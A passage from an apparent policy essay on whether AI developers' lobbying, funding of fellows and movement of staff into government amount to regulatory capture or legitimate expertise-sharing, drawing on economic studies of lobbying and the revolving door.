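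The point about the exemption is good but slightly overstated. A smaller company that trains a model above SB 53's computing threshold still has to publish a short report on it and tell the state about critical incidents, though it is exempt from the heavier duties, including the safety framework. The point about customers is weaker. A rule on frontier models would affect start-ups that train their own, which compete with Anthropic, but not those that build apps on Anthropic's models, which are its customers. Anthropic could support its customers and still welcome having fewer competitors.

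Anthropic's later proposals are better evidence. In July 2025 it suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million for transparency duties, according to PPC Land. Its June 2026 framework proposed covering only developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). A company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to raise the revenue cutoff fivefold. However, Amodei said Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion within nine months, and a start-up growing that fast would soon exceed any of these thresholds.

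The same framework asked much more of the companies it did cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal power to block dangerous deployments. Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, replied in August 2026 that this would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while China raced ahead. Amodei said that Anthropic tried hard to write proposals that slowed the frontier companies and favoured smaller ones, and that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, arguing that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

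### The fellowships

Some critics extended the accusation from companies to charities. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service received the money and ran the fellowships. Critics told Politico that this network was steering Washington's attention towards far-off catastrophes and away from present harms, and steering policy towards licensing rules that would suit the leading developers. Open Philanthropy also had ties to two of those developers. It had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

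In response, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy denied working on behalf of the top AI companies.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a broader version of the accusation in an essay on policymakers and builders, which groups "large philanthropic networks" with older corporations as funders of advocacy that spreads fear and entrenches incumbents. But the two kinds of funder differ. A foundation that pays for fellows because its staff believe AI could kill people is a pressure group, perhaps an unusually well-placed one, and its influence would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition only if it acted for the developers. The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are a reason to ask for disclosure, but they do not show that a fellow changed a bill to suit either company.

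Two months later, Politico found a case that more closely resembled capture. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for another group of AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress has hosted fellows on outside salaries for decades, partly because it pays for so few scientific staff of its own. It does need the expertise, but it still matters who funds the fellows.

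### Who else might capture a regulator

Two academic works focus on the design of regulation rather than on particular companies. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that capture is a serious danger for AI safety regulation and that supporters of regulation need to take it into account. The concern is sensible. A captured safety agency could be worse than none if its approval led the public to trust models that nobody had properly checked, which would be strong capture.

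Ball works from public-choice economics, which studies regulation by asking what officials, politicians and lobbyists each stand to gain. He accepts that companies often shape rules in their own favour, usually through ordinary contact and superior knowledge rather than corruption. But he doubts that this is the main danger, since technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He worries more about incumbents outside the AI industry that stand to lose business to it, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. If one agency controlled the technology, each group could press it for protection, for instance by asking it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

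Ball's claim about technology companies is a little generous. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that platforms keep their protection from lawsuits only if they had systems for finding illegal content, which Facebook already had. But the worry about the professions seems right, and people who discuss AI capture rarely mention it.

Ball proposes a market in regulators instead. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and developers who chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Competition between the bodies would make it harder for one interest group to control them all. It could also let developers choose whichever body has the easiest requirements, but Ball recognises this danger and proposes safeguards. The protection from lawsuits would also be valuable to the companies that critics accuse of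 seeking favours.

### Testing the charge

The companies' conduct only partly fits this view. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills. In May 2025 Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this testimony with his earlier call for licences. If OpenAI wanted licensing in 2023 as a barrier to competitors, it had no obvious reason to drop the idea just as cheap open models were becoming more competitive. A simpler explanation is that Altman's support for regulation changes with the political climate.

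Anthropic fits this view better, because it has kept supporting bills. It split from other developers again over a Massachusetts proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. But Amodei told KQED that he'd had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. A company hoping to keep competitors out would want rigid, expensive tests.

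Anthropic could also gain in a subtler way. It markets itself to businesses as the careful developer and already publishes the sort of safety framework that SB 53 requires. A law that makes everyone do the same costs Anthropic little and puts more pressure on large rivals with less careful safety practices. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Amodei's 2026 proposals are partly a means of building credibility and strengthening the company's market position. If so, small firms are not the target, and the public may well be better off.

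The charge has become more plausible since the summer of 2026, because the leading developers have returned to something like Altman's first idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each proposed a body to certify frontier models. Amodei wants a federal agency that has the power from the start to block releases. Altman prefers an American-led international forum. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. His design needs the closest scrutiny, because a certifying body funded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could exclude competitors, as North Carolina's dental board did, unless outsiders held most of the seats. Small developers already complain that the government's 2026 testing framework shut them out.

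The developers' commercial interests do not settle whether their warnings are true. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It resisted regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont had a commercial motive, but the ozone layer was in fact thinning. Similarly, Anthropic's revenue might explain why it makes a claim about biological weapons, but the claim itself still has to be assessed.

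Lobbying by a leading developer to remove an exemption for small firms, or to lower a threshold it already exceeded, would be strong evidence for the charge. Internal messages that tied support for a rule to a particular rival would be stronger still, and lawsuits between AI companies might yet reveal some. The charge would also gain strong support if closed developers backed a ban on publishing model weights that went well beyond what tests of those models could justify. Economists could also look for companies near the $500 million line that gave up frontier training because of compliance costs. Much of that evidence is not yet available, since Illinois's yearly audits, probably the most expensive duty in any of the state laws, do not begin until 2028.

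## The view that this is ordinary politics and needed expertise

Research on lobbying gives some reason to doubt that AI companies have unusual influence. Critics who fear weak rules and critics who fear rules written to favor the leading developers both believe they do, but companies in every large industry brief legislators, hire lobbyists and lend out specialists, and they often lose. AI developers may be doing what banks and telephone companies have done for decades, in a field where governments know less than usual.

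### Advice from people with an interest

On the informational theory of lobbying, legislators are protected by knowing that a Google lobbyist works for Google, because they discount a claim according to who makes it. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, explain how such claims can still be useful. If a company always gains by exaggerating what a rule would cost, legislators shouldn't believe its exact figure, but they may be able to believe that the cost is high rather than low. The closer the company's aims are to theirs, the more detail they can believe. Lobbies with opposite biases are more informative together, because each is credible about a different part of the range of possible costs.

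Discounting only works if somebody might check. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, modelled a politician who must keep a policy or change it and wants to do what voters prefer. A lobbyist knows what voters prefer but wants the change regardless, and pays no penalty for lying. The politician can take the lobbyist's word or pay to check it. If the lobbyist never lied, the politician would stop checking, and if the politician never checked, the lobbyist would always lie. So the lobbyist bluffs some of the time and the politician checks some of the time. The chance of a wrong decision is then

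p × c/(h − c) × l/b

where p is the chance that voters want the change, c the cost of checking, h the harm to the politician of deciding wrongly, l the cost of lobbying and b the value of the change to the lobbyist. (The formula holds as long as checking costs no more than half of h.)

Suppose p is 30%, checking costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision, and lobbying costs half of what the change is worth. When voters oppose the change, the lobbyist bluffs about 11% of the time. The politician checks half the claims and decides wrongly in just under 4% of all cases. If checking costs twice as much, bluffing rises to 29% and wrong decisions to 10%. That is still better than the result without lobbying if the politician could not afford independent research, since they would keep the policy and be wrong 30% of the time. But if the politician would have done the research without a lobbyist,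 lobbying leaves voters worse off, because that research would have prevented every wrong decision.

In Rasmusen's model, the lobbyist has private knowledge of public opinion rather than of technology, but the reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A congressional office with one aide working on AI probably gains from listening to a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute can run its own tests, so it has more to lose if it takes a developer's word instead.

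Clients do not seem to pay lobbyists mainly for information, however. In a study that Bombardini and Trebbi carried out with Marianne Bertrand, American lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew, taking up a new subject when a member of Congress moved to a committee that dealt with it. Other economists whose work Bombardini and Trebbi review found that former Senate aides lost 24% of their lobbying income when the senator they had worked for left office. The aides still had their expertise, so clients must have been paying for the connection. But the specialist lobbyists whom politicians dealt with were more evenly divided between the parties than other lobbyists were, as one would expect if politicians wanted to hear experts with opposing biases.

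### Free help for people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if their main aim were to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that lobbyists mostly help these allies get more done on positions they already hold. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff for them. A lobbyist who works on a single issue can give an ally research, draft amendments, a count of likely votes and advice on procedure.

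Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a government grant. Suppose a lobbyist saves a senator's office ten hours by writing a speech on AI the senator was going to give anyway. The office might spend three of those hours on AI and seven on farm policy. Lobbyists therefore prefer something closer to a matching grant, in which the office gets the help only if it contributes its own time. If the lobbyist instead offers to develop an amendment with one of the senator's aides, the aide has to drop other work, and the office spends more of its effort on AI.

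If this view is right, lobbyists would concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee leaders, and ignore their opponents. They would try to change minds only when a legislator has no firm view, a public vote is coming and the result is uncertain. Legislators would sometimes phone lobbyists themselves. Groups with no money for campaigns would also get access if their research is useful, as AI safety groups have. For example, the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047.

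This makes much of the contact between developers and legislators look innocent. If a developer's lawyer drafts a preemption clause for a senator who has always disliked state regulation, the lawyer hasn't bribed or persuaded anyone. Hall and Deardorff still saw a harm in lobbying, because businesses can afford far more of this help than other groups, and legislators who match it with their own staff's time have less left for everyone else's problems. "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised," they wrote. So a legislator's sincerity is a weaker defence against the charge of capture than it sounds. A committee whose members all vote honestly could still neglect a good bill because nobody had offered to help write it.

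### What the companies know

The case for talking to developers is strongest where the government cannot do its job without them. In October 2013 the US government opened healthcare.gov, a website for buying health insurance. It crashed at once, and only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. The White House turned to its chief technology officer, Todd Park, who had come from the technology industry. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) opens with this episode to introduce a formal model of what happens when industry insiders take government jobs. The paper also cites a survey (Lewis and Richardson, 2017) in which most American federal executives said they could not recruit the best people, and almost 40% said that an inadequately skilled workforce hindered their agency's mission.

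Governments have more trouble getting the expertise they need for AI than for a website. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel argues that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is almost entirely inside the companies a regulator would oversee. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became Britain's AI Safety Institute, wrote in September 2023 that his department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived that June. Pay is a large part of the problem. In 2025, the ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year, while Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people get offers like that, but a testing body wants to hire some of them.

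Legislators who lack this knowledge can write rules that don't work as intended. Early proposals for frontier AI laws mostly classified models by the computing power used to train them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better the longer it computed before answering, so training compute alone no longer accounted for how powerful a model was. Hardly anyone in a legislature could have foreseen this change, which OpenAI's researchers knew was coming.

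Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this the technical deficit of government. They point out that nearly every government that has tried to regulate AI has left the detailed work to outside bodies that set technical standards. Clark works at Anthropic and has an interest in the matter, but the article does not argue for simply trusting companies, and it also describes a democratic deficit. How much risk to accept in return for a faster or cheaper service is a question of values, which engineers have no special authority to answer.

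Hadfield and Clark also point out that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its own engineers cannot foresee or test them all, which weakens the claim that developers hold the knowledge. Developers know best how a model was built and what their unreleased models can do, but a hospital may know more about how the model fails on a ward, and a teacher about how it affects homework. A government that consults only developers therefore overlooks other experts.

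Public bodies can also hire people who have the knowledge they need. In Hübert and colleagues' formal model, an interest group offers a government well-made policy in exchange for concessions on its content, and the government accepts because it could not do the work itself. If someone from the group takes a government job, the government can produce good policy on its own and has less reason to make concessions, so the industry loses influence. However, the model assumes that new officials cannot change what the government wants, and most people who worry about the revolving door fear that they will. The result therefore shows that technical skill within government can counter industry influence, but not whether this effect is larger than any influence former insiders have on the government's goals.

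### Opponents who win

Pluralists, the political scientists who see policy as the outcome of competition between organised groups, think this competition limits what any one group can get. The best evidence for their view comes from *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), which followed 98 randomly selected issues in American national politics, using interviews with more than 300 people and data on over 1,200 organisations. Businesses had much more money than citizens' groups overall, but on a given issue money tended to be split fairly evenly between the opposing sides, because poorer groups often had rich allies. Organisations with more resources were no more likely to be on the winning side.

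One of their cases was a 3% federal tax on telephone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish it, including large telephone companies and consumer organisations, and no organised group defended it. In 2000 the House voted to abolish it, with only two members against. The Senate had other priorities and didn't act before the session ended, and by the next session the budget surplus was gone. In another case, banks repeatedly failed to stop credit unions from taking on more customers, partly because, as a bank lobbyist admitted, the public thought of credit unions as small family businesses.

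AI politics since 2023 has partly fit this description. Developers have disagreed in public about open models and state bills, and companies and investors now fund rival super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. In 2025 child-safety groups and state officials of both parties helped defeat the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which several large developers supported and Anthropic opposed. Safety groups got SB 1047 through the California legislature despite opposition from large developers, but the governor vetoed it. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Those limits apply to the studios as employers that use AI, and they place no obligations on developers.

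### Where the opponents are missing

Averages from 98 issues can hide a lot of variation. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a book from the same project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, and that 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. They attributed much of this to a strong bias in Washington towards the status quo. Existing federal AI policy is largely voluntary, so a developer that wants no binding federal law gets its way if nothing changes. The same bias works against developers when they want something new, and it may have helped to defeat the moratorium. The findings should therefore be more reassuring to people who fear an industry-written statute than to those who fear no statute at all. Baumgartner and colleagues also thought that the lobbying community reflected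 elite interests so strongly that it would not alter the balance of power unless its membership changed.

Rival developers sometimes want the same policy. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google, which sell to many of the same customers, both asked the White House to protect the use of copyrighted work in training. Authors and publishers can hire their own lawyers and lobbyists. But when developers agree on a narrow rule about who pays if a model injures someone, the people who will be injured don't yet know it, and no trade association represents them.

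Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, found that business loses influence over the rules on an issue as the public cares more about it. Companies do better on quiet issues, partly because governments need their expertise to understand technical questions, according to *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. Parents will write to a senator about a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself, but hardly anyone writes about how a standards committee defines a "serious incident", though the definition may decide whether the developer has to report the case. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study of 98 issues, accept that business can be effective when its opponents cannot contest every issue.

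The European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which published its guidelines in 2019, is a good example of quiet drafting. According to von Knebel, only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and the group removed its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Industry representatives had wanted a "positive vision". The companies' presence seems to have affected what the guidelines left out, but it did not make them worthless, since they still won praise around the world.

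The ordinary-politics view also has an internal tension. Informational theory relies on officials hearing from both sides and comparing their claims. If Hall and Deardorff are right, each side mostly lobbies its own allies, so the same legislator seldom hears both. Competition between lobbies may then balance the votes on a bill without correcting anyone's factual errors. Public hearings and written consultations help because they put opposing claims in front of the same officials.

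Defenders of the ordinary-politics view can fairly reply to much of this that no group in any field can attend every meeting, and that one group's absence does not show that those who attended did anything wrong. Excluding developers would make the drafting of technical rules worse without bringing in unions or parents' groups. Paying for the missing people to attend would be more useful. Canada's energy regulator already funds non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in hearings, and two Peruvian regulators publish a list of the comments they receive with reasons for accepting or rejecting each. Von Knebel recommends both practices for AI, along with better pay for regulators' own staff.

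But even if a government needs experts, who should choose and pay them is still an open question. American drug companies fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviewing through fees. Von Knebel links this dependence to faster approvals and to more drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, though faster approval also gets good medicines to patients sooner. An AI testing body funded by a compulsory levy would face similar pressure to work quickly. It would still be better off than one that relied on donated staff or computing power, because a developer that disliked a test result could not stop paying.

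## How to tell capture from expertise-sharing

People who hold the three views mostly agree about who lobbied, who changed jobs and which clauses disappeared from which bills, but they disagree about causes and effects. Critics who think developers are capturing their overseers believe the industry's money changes votes, while defenders of ordinary politics think most of the money goes to politicians who already agreed with the industry. A government tester who used to work for a developer, or hopes to, may go easy on the company or may know especially well where to look for faults. A testing body that needs a developer's permission to see a model may keep quiet about what it finds, or may speak freely and learn more than it could from outside. On legislation, one camp of critics expects lobbying to have made developers' duties lighter, while the other expects it to have made them heavier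 in ways that only the largest companies can afford.

Meetings and hires are consistent with all three views, so researchers need cases where capture and expertise-sharing would produce different results. Economists and political scientists have found a few such cases in other industries.

### Carpenter's standard of proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things. There must be a benchmark for the public interest that others could contest. Policy must have shifted away from that benchmark towards the industry's interests. And the industry must have deliberately acted in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

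The benchmark comes first because "away from the public interest" means nothing without one. Carpenter and Moss want it to be "defeasible", meaning that someone could in principle show it to be wrong. "Travellers are better off when new airlines can compete on fares" meets this standard, because an opponent could point to small towns that lost their flights. "Good regulation is whatever an honest regulator would choose" does not, because no fact could count against it. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible sources for a benchmark, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them.

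To show a shift, a researcher needs a baseline, such as what legislators intended when they passed the law. The shift also has to appear across several decisions, because one lenient decision may be a mistake.

The industry's part is the hardest to prove. Companies nearly always have a motive, and almost any rule benefits some company, so neither motive nor benefit is enough to prove capture. The company must have acted with the intent to change policy, and its actions must have made a difference. If the government would have made a change anyway, lobbying hard for it is not capture. Carpenter and Moss apply the same requirement to cultural capture, counting a general shift of opinion in favour of business only if companies deliberately worked to bring it about.

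US airline regulation, the usual example of strong capture, shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Critics argued for years that the Civil Aeronautics Board failed the public, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that the board, like regulators generally, used its discretion to favour the companies it oversaw. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case that comes closest, but even here they call proof of the airlines' own role elusive.

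A standard this strict will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge this but accept it because they think false diagnoses are far more common. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of their book, also notes how high the standard is. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that a bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, while the prospect of an industry job can influence officials without one, because they can see which colleagues the industry hired and infer what it rewards. If companies reward lenient officials without ever saying so, a search for written evidence of intent will find nothing. It therefore seems reasonable to accept a clear enough pattern of rewards as partial evidence of intent.

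### Why agreement between a rule and a company's wishes is not enough

Many researchers have skipped most of these steps and looked only at whether a rule matched what an industry wanted. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) lists explanations other than capture for such a match. Officials may be representing voters, some of whom work in the industry. They may have sound reasons to treat some companies differently, as when a drug regulator trusts a manufacturer with a long safety record. Or the industry and the public may want the same thing, as food companies and shoppers both want to avoid food poisoning outbreaks.

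Stigler advised economists to deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects, whatever its stated purpose. The problem with this method, according to the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, is that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners, and for an organisation that represents them, is almost certain to find both.

A company's silence about a rule doesn't show that it did anything to keep the rule in place. For example, in 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms no longer asked for changes to the limits on cotton dust in American workplaces once they had paid to comply with them. He presumed that the firms now liked the limits because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. He may have been right, but rules also survive because Congress finds it hard to change anything or because the public supports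 them.

Evidence of intent can mislead too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had recently created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, and that as it got older it would lean towards "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. It shows that a well-placed observer expected the commission to become friendly and wanted the railways to use it, but it doesn't show that the commission did become friendly. A leaked email in which an AI lobbyist boasted about friends in an agency would call for the same caution.

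### What clients pay lobbyists for

Clients may pay a former Senate aide for knowledge or for contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found evidence that they pay for contacts. Such aides' lobbying income fell 24% when the senator they had worked for left office, and the drop was immediate and long-lasting.

In their 2010 working paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that the fall was larger when the departing senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), they found a sharp fall after a small group of unexpected departures too. These cases matter because a planned retirement might coincide with other changes, such as an ageing lobbyist deciding to take on less work.

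Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested both explanations on about 37,000 people who lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. Because the median donation was only $500, they took donations as a sign of an existing relationship rather than an attempt to buy one. This measure is rough, since only 38.6% of the 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress had donated to that relative.

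When a politician changed committees, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up the new committee's subjects, as people selling access would. Their work overlapped with those subjects 17% to 77% more than other lobbyists' work did, depending on which other differences the economists controlled for.

Specialist lobbyists connected to a politician were more likely than non-specialists to come from the other party, a sign that politicians also want information. About 17% of the connected non-specialists came from the other party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59.1%.

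Clients paid 3% to 5% more for a lobbying job if the team included a specialist in one of the job's subjects, and 8% to 10% more if someone on the team had a connection to a politician who worked on one of those subjects. When spending on a subject rose, its specialists did not earn noticeably more, and non-specialists began lobbying on it.

Bertrand and colleagues do not conclude that connected lobbyists are corrupt. A politician may trust a familiar lobbyist not to mislead them, and the client may be paying for that trust. These studies also don't show that lobbying changed a law, so they don't meet the second step of Carpenter's standard. Five years later, Bombardini and Trebbi reviewed the field and still listed fully measuring the harm lobbying does to the public among its main open questions.

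Official registers also miss some lobbying. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) studied former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when these officials joined.

### How the next job affects an official's decisions

An official who hopes for a job in industry might be lenient, to make friends, or strict, to show skill. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested both predictions at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected,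 whether it referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

On average, the lawyers who left for law firms had been at least as tough as the others. The difference was clearest among those who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where both their skills and their contacts would be worth most. In their 2014 manuscript, deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers bound for a firm at the 75th percentile for such work with lawyers at the median. The first group's cases had 28% higher damages and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive.

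Some results pointed the other way. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff, which are the situations where contacts would be most useful. The researchers also studied a smaller sample of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in toughness.

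The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer who wanted to do someone a favour might have prevented a case, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated without bringing one. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found no extra leniency in them. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was not fully reassured. He told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still described the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive.

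Patent examiners are easier to study because each decision on an application leaves a record. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared American examiners' decisions with their later careers. The data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners had left for law firms, according to the patent attorneys Boult. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

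That alone wouldn't prove favouritism, because an examiner might admire a firm's work, approve more of it and later want to join. But Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that examiners were lenient towards firms that might have hired them but hadn't. In a 2017 draft, they inferred this from the firms' locations. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, even though having vacancies doesn't make a firm's applications better. The resulting patents were broader, and later patents cited them less often, a common sign of low quality. According to the study's appendix, examiners also struck out 1.42 fewer claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers) when the applicant was a future employer.

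This comes close to meeting Carpenter's standard. Patent quality is a benchmark people can debate, and decisions departed further from it when firms had jobs to offer. There is less evidence that the firms meant to reward leniency. They may have wanted people who knew how the patent office worked.

The SEC lawyers may have been tough and the patent examiners soft because of what their next employers stood to gain. A firm that defends companies against the SEC can see how good the agency's trial lawyers are in court, and tough SEC enforcement brings it clients. A firm that files patent applications gains directly from each one an examiner grants. Timing may matter too. Credit-rating analysts who later joined a company they had rated tended to be tough on it until their last year in the job, according to a study that deHaan and colleagues cite. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving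 Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency, so a finding about one office is weak evidence about another.

The same approach works for information capture. If Wagner's account applied to written comments on AI rules, companies would send agencies more technical evidence than anyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against capture through written comments, but it has no bearing on what companies told officials in private.

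### How much one observation should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, helps to explain why a hire should change few minds. An observation is informative only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that industry has captured an AI agency and a 70% chance that their dealings are expertise-sharing, leaving other explanations aside. The agency then hires a senior employee of a developer. That would be likely either way, with a probability of 0.9 under capture and 0.8 under expertise-sharing. The new probability of capture is

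(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83, or about 33%.

Now suppose that, instead of hiring anyone, the agency deletes a rule that independent experts supported and gives no reason. This has a probability of 0.6 under capture and 0.15 under expertise-sharing, so the result is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.285, or about 63%.

The deletion is four times as likely under capture as under expertise-sharing, while the hire is only 1.125 times as likely. Ten independent hires would raise the probability of capture from 30% to 58%, but hires are seldom independent. A government that recruits from industry because it can't find skilled people elsewhere will probably make all ten, so the tenth adds very little evidence of capture.

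People can also disagree about the inputs. Someone who started at 10% would end at 31% after the deletion, and someone who started at 60% would end at 86%. A reader who thinks the independent experts were wrong about the rule, and that a well-advised agency would have deleted it half the time, would go from 30% to only 34%.

### What to look for in AI policy

The table applies this reasoning to the main channels of influence. Observations in the last column may still be worth reporting, but both explanations predict them.

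| Channel | Favours capture | Favours expertise-sharing | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and lobbying | Politicians change position after receiving support, while similar politicians without it do not | Politicians use a lobbyist's facts after opponents have checked them | A company spends heavily on politicians who already agreed with it |
| Staff | Officials treat a past or likely future employer more gently than its rivals, above all when it is hiring | Recruits from industry find faults that colleagues missed, including at their old company | An agency hires from a developer |
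| Access for testing | A testing body softens or withholds a finding after a developer threatens to end access | The body publishes unwelcome findings and keeps its access | A developer agrees to a test |
| Information | Officials rely on company data that nobody else can check, and ignore contrary evidence | Outsiders repeat the company's analysis and get the same answer | A company sends a long technical comment |
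| Text of laws | After a company's private request, legislators drop a duty that independent experts supported, or add one that mainly burdens its rivals, and give no public reason | An edit corrects an error that the company's critics also recognise | The final wording matches what a company wanted |

Several of these entries depend on a judgement about what is good for the public, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed differed widely on that. An article in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes this as a problem for the whole subject, because researchers lack both metrics for identifying capture and qualified auditors who could apply them without bias. Decisions about frontier AI are also harder to judge by their results. Tabakovic and Wollmann could count how often later patents cited the ones that examiners had granted, but many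 of the disasters that frontier-AI laws aim to prevent have not happened and may never, so a lenient decision can look harmless for years even if it was unwise.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a benchmark before they look at who lobbied. They could judge a public body, such as a testing office, against its own published aims, without first settling how strict AI law should be. But this doesn't help if companies influenced those aims. Researchers could also use several benchmarks, since a change that looks bad for safety, competition and public accountability is better evidence of capture than one that looks bad only for safety.

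Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than a regulator quietly weakening a rule, because voters have had a chance to approve it. Critics who allege that industry captured an AI bill therefore have more to prove. They would need to show that companies changed what the politicians did, and explain why the politicians' choice is a poor guide to what the public wanted.

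## Lobbying and election money

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter, and super PACs must report their donors and payments. Money is therefore the easiest channel of influence to count. These disclosures show how much a company spent but very little about what it wanted or whether it succeeded, so they can easily be misread.

### What the companies report

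OpenAI reported about $260,000 of federal lobbying for 2023, and Meta reported $19.3 million. In 2025 OpenAI spent just under $3 million and Meta $26.3 million, while Nvidia's spending rose from roughly $0.6 million to almost $5 million in a single year. These 2025 figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, as cited in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

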